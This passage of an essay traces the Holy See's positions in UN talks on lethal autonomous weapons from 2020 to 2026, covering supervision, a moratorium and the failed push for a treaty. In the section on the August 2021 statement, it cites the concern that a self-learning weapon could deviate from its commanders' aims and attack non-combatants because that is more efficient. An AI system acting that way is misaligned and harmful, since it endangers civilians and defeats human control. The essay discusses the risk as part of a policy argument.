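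Acheson argued that governments could avoid the veto by negotiating elsewhere, as they had done with landmines and cluster munitions. Austria and Ireland were already doing this in 2019 for explosive weapons in populated areas, which Jurkovič had also condemned in November 2018, but they sought a political declaration, not a treaty. In its known statements from 2018 and 2019, the Holy See did not suggest moving the LAWS talks out of the CCW. While the talks stayed there, the ban it wanted needed the consent of governments that had already refused to negotiate one.

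## What did the Holy See say while the pandemic disrupted the talks, and what followed?

The CCW parties had given the Group of Governmental Experts until December 2021 to agree on recommendations, and the group lost most of its first year to the pandemic. No statement by the Holy See from the 2020 talks is known to survive. Its next known statement to the group dates from August 2021, two months after Pope Francis appointed Jurkovič to another post.

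### The timetable

The GGE had planned to meet for five days in June 2020 and five in August, with Ambassador Jānis Kārkliņš of Latvia in the chair. The June session was cancelled because of Covid-19, according to Reaching Critical Will's *2020 CCW Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems*. Kārkliņš instead asked governments to write to him by 1 August about how they understood the eleven guiding principles and would put them into practice at home.

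Governments then disagreed over whether to meet online. Bruun (2021), in a chapter on the 2020 talks for the Stockholm institute's next yearbook, reports that most were willing, including France and the United States. Pakistan, South Africa and Venezuela were among those that objected, and critics cited time differences and some delegations' lack of the right technology. Russia wanted to wait until everyone could meet in person. The group met partly online on 21–25 September, under Gjorgjinski, who had replaced Kārkliņš in August. Fifty-six states took part, compared with an average of 90 at the eight earlier meetings. Russia stayed away, and the group took no decisions.

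A second session, planned for 2–6 November, never took place, partly because of the pandemic. According to Human Rights Watch, another reason was that Russia objected to the partly online format and insisted that the September meeting had "no official status". The dispute contributed to the last-minute postponement of the parties' annual meeting, due later in November. Bruun suggests that some states, Russia in particular, may have exploited the argument over formalities to halt the process.

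The parties agreed on new dates, in writing, only in April 2021. The GGE met informally in June and resumed formal talks in August under a Belgian chair, four months before its deadline.

### The Holy See's part in 2020

Neither Human Rights Watch's list nor Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2020 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* includes the Holy See among the states that sent commentaries. The chair had asked states to judge the principles, so this was the Holy See's best opportunity to do so. The deadline was not strict, since Israel and Italy sent their papers on 31 August and the United States on 1 September. However, Pakistan, the first state to back a ban, did not send its own commentary. It could rely on one from the Non-Aligned Movement, whereas the Holy See had no such group to write on its behalf.

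The Holy See attended the September session, in person or online, according to Stop Killer Robots' *Diplomatic talks re-convene*. It is missing from the list of speakers in Reaching Critical Will's *Statements from the 2020 CCW Group of Governmental Experts*, but that list is incomplete. It contains 41 states, while Human Rights Watch counted 46 that spoke and cites statements by New Zealand and Norway, which the list omits.

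A short statement by the Holy See could therefore have been left off the list, though this is unlikely. Human Rights Watch names 13 states that objected to the use of autonomous weapons against people. The Holy See is not among them, though it would almost certainly have made that objection if it had spoken. It also did not co-author either of the two joint papers from June 2021 that Human Rights Watch cites, but these are only examples of what governments submitted that month.

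Other delegations made the Holy See's main argument in September. Sri Lanka said that even a weapon able to make the judgements required by IHL would raise serious moral objections. It argued that the real issue was whether a machine should decide on a person's life or death, "irrespective of how precise the target may be". This answers the case for the weapons based on their precision, which Jurkovič is not recorded as addressing in 2019. France and Turkey were among the 13 states that objected to using the weapons against people, although both had opposed new international law.

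Several delegations also said openly that the principles were not enough, which no known statement by the Holy See says. Sri Lanka said they were never meant to be the rules for these weapons and were not sufficient for that purpose. Algeria called them "not an end in themselves" and wanted a legal foundation for them. Pakistan and Venezuela agreed that they were insufficient. Finland and France had taken a different view in their written commentaries, saying that governments could start applying the principles nationally.

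According to Bruun, states agreed that year that human control was a means of complying with IHL, not an end in itself. On that view, an army could do without human control if a machine complied just as well. The Holy See had reason to contest this, because it believed that a person should make the decision to kill even then.

The Holy See's silence is poor evidence that it had changed its mind. Registration for the September session opened only days beforehand, which the campaign thought had probably reduced attendance. The campaign counted 30 countries in favour of a ban, the same number as at the end of 2019, when the Holy See was one of them.

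### Pope Francis's address to the United Nations

In September 2020, outside the Geneva talks, Pope Francis told the UN General Assembly that LAWS would change warfare irreversibly, "detaching it further from human agency". Stop Killer Robots' *75th UN Assembly* (2020) describes this as his first explicit comment on the subject and speculates that the Vatican might be preparing to do more.

The address gave the Holy See's position more authority but few new arguments. Tomasi had already warned of an irreversible change in warfare, and Jurkovič had spoken in March 2019 about how removing human agency would affect the law. Francis also urged states to "break with the present climate of distrust", which he connected with the erosion of multilateralism and with new military technology. That fits Jurkovič's belief that only a multilateral agreement could deal with LAWS, and distrust was a fair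 description of the talks that autumn. But in the passages the campaign quotes, Francis neither asks for a treaty nor mentions the guiding principles.

The Holy See did not follow up on the address in the General Assembly's disarmament committee in October. It is not among the 37 states that the campaign lists as having raised autonomous weapons there.

### The mission's statement of August 2021

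On 5 June 2021, the Holy See's press office announced Jurkovič's appointment as nuncio to Canada. The announcement does not give the day he left Geneva, so he may still have been there when the GGE met informally later that month. No statement by him at that meeting is known.

On 3 August the Holy See's mission in Geneva made a statement to the GGE. The Catholic News Service report, carried as Catholic Review's *Vatican* (2021), does not name the speaker. The mission said that the rules of war call for "interpretation, good faith and prudential judgment". Because these depend partly on circumstances that change during an operation, it said, a human being is irreplaceable. Jurkovič had made much the same point in March 2019, when he spoke of saving the spirit of the rules.

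The rest was more technical than anything in the surviving extracts from his 2019 speech. The mission warned about swarms of "kamikaze" mini drones, especially in cities. It said that a swarm without direct human supervision could misidentify its targets because of a hidden bias learned from limited data.

For example, engineers might train a drone's software on images of fighters, most of whom carry a rocket launcher on one shoulder. The software may learn to treat any long tube on a shoulder as a weapon, and could then target a plumber carrying a pipe. A hundred drones running the same software could all make this mistake on the same afternoon, endangering many more people than one soldier who made it.

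The mission's other technical worry was that a weapon able to learn or reprogram itself is to some degree unpredictable. It might "deviate" into attacking non-combatants because doing so made it more efficient, which would break the rule of distinction.

These are versions of what Mauri called the technological objection, and better engineering could largely answer them. An army could test its software on more varied data or prevent a weapon from learning after its release. Argentina had proposed limits on self-learning at the September 2020 session. The dangers the mission described therefore support regulation at least as strongly as a complete ban.

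In its opening sentence, the news agency reports the Vatican as saying that the use of these weapons violates international treaties, but in the quotations that follow, the mission says only that they "could" lead to violations. The mission does not seem to have claimed that LAWS were already illegal in all circumstances.

It also made a moral argument that did not depend on the state of the technology. It said that morality, spiritual values and "soldierly virtues" still forbid some conduct that IHL does not explicitly prohibit, and that the end does not justify the means. The report does not present this as a reply to the American and British case for precision, but it still answers that case: if the end does not justify the means, fewer deaths would not be enough to justify letting a machine choose whom to kill. A government that judges weapons by their results would not accept that premise.

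### Human supervision and the moratorium

The GGE failed to agree on a way forward in early December 2021. The Sixth Review Conference opened the following week, and the Holy See submitted a working paper to it (CCW/CONF.VI/WP.3). Monsignor John Putzer, then the mission's chargé d'affaires, addressed the conference on 15 December. Vatican News reported that he called for "adequate, meaningful, and consistent human supervision" of weapons systems and explained the purpose of each adjective.

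Putzer said that only adequate supervision can preserve ethical principles and ensure that IHL is obeyed, but this does not specify how much supervision is enough. Meaningful supervision means the constant reference to the human person that Putzer drew from the Martens Clause. It covers research and development as well as use, so it applies to engineers as well as officers.

Consistent supervision, the most concrete of the three, means that a weapon must never be able to go against the main purpose or result that the people in command have set for it. This limits how armies may build weapons, since it rules out the ability itself, even if the weapon never uses it.

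In 2016, Jurkovič's delegation defined LAWS by the absence of "human supervision" but did not explain the term. Putzer's account partly explains it, but would not clearly settle the case of the drone and the ammunition lorry. The drone did what the officer had prescribed, so it did not contradict the order. The fault was that nobody reconsidered that order. Only the word "adequate" could cover this failure, and Putzer did not say whether adequate supervision requires a person to be watching and able to stop the attack.

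Nine states, including Austria, Brazil, Germany and Ireland, had been more specific in a joint paper in 2020. They wanted human supervisors to be able to prevent a weapon from redefining its mission without human approval, which is close to Putzer's third requirement. They also wanted people to be able to interrupt or deactivate the weapon's autonomous functions. The United States might even have accepted Putzer's third requirement if it stood alone, because the US view is that machines should carry out their commanders' intentions. It would object to any rule that someone must approve each strike.

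Putzer asked states to start negotiating a legally binding instrument and to observe a moratorium on developing and using LAWS in the meantime. His goal was much the same as in Jurkovič's 2018 call for a prohibition. Putzer was more explicit about the legal form, but his emphasis on supervision was more compatible with a treaty that regulates some weapons and bans others.

The reported passages of Jurkovič's 2018 and 2019 speeches do not include a call for the moratorium, although Vatican News described the Holy See as repeating that call. A moratorium does follow from his argument for precaution. If states had to act before these weapons became normal, years of negotiation without any restraint could mean they acted too late. But states could ignore a voluntary moratorium, just as they could ignore non-binding principles. A collective moratorium under the CCW would also have needed the consent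 of the governments that were blocking negotiations.

Putzer's last proposal was an international organisation for artificial intelligence, through which all states could share scientific and technological information for peaceful uses. His wording closely follows Article IV of the nuclear non-proliferation treaty, which promises states access to peaceful nuclear technology. The resemblance suggests a similar bargain, where states give up a weapon but keep the benefits of the science behind it. It would also meet the concern in principle (j) that arms control should not hold back civilian technology.

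### The position in December 2026

The Holy See has kept to these demands. Archbishop Ettore Balestrero, its Permanent Observer in Geneva since 2023, asked the GGE for a treaty and a moratorium in August 2024 (Catholic News Agency, *Vatican again calls for a moratorium on killer robots*, 2024). In May 2025, at the United Nations in New York, the Holy See (2025) supported a binding instrument "prohibiting" LAWS by 2026 and called for "meaningful human control", a term Jurkovič's mission had tended to avoid. Pope Leo XIV also wrote about control in his May 2026 encyclical, *Magnifica humanitas*. Human Rights Watch quotes his demand that responsibility be "clearly defined at every stage", from the designers of these systems to the people who rely on them for decisions.

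The Holy See cited the encyclical in a paper for the CCW's Seventh Review Conference in November 2026. Catholic Culture's *Holy See articulates position on lethal autonomous weapons systems* quotes the Holy See's renewed call for a moratorium, with a "clear and specific prohibition" on systems that target human beings or can be expected to cause accidental casualties. According to InfoVaticana's *La Santa Sede pide en Ginebra prohibir las armas autónomas* (2026), a binding instrument would prohibit those systems and regulate the rest. This proposal is narrower than the general ban Jurkovič requested, since it could permit a ship's gun that shoots down incoming missiles by itself. It is also easier to draft, because negotiators could ban some weapons without first deciding exactly when a weapon becomes fully autonomous.

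The conference did not agree to negotiate such an instrument. The GGE had completed its 2024–2026 mandate with a report adopted on 3 September. Løvold, who writes for Lex International, a group that campaigns for a treaty, calls the report heavily watered down in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026). A clear majority at the conference backed negotiations on a binding protocol by 2028, but Russia rejected the word "negotiate". Early on 21 November the parties settled for a mandate to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", without deciding whether it would be binding, and dropped the words "prohibitions and restrictions" from the text. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that Izumi Nakamitsu, still the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement" but conceded that the glass might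 be half empty. The instrument could still become a binding protocol by 2028 if no party objects.
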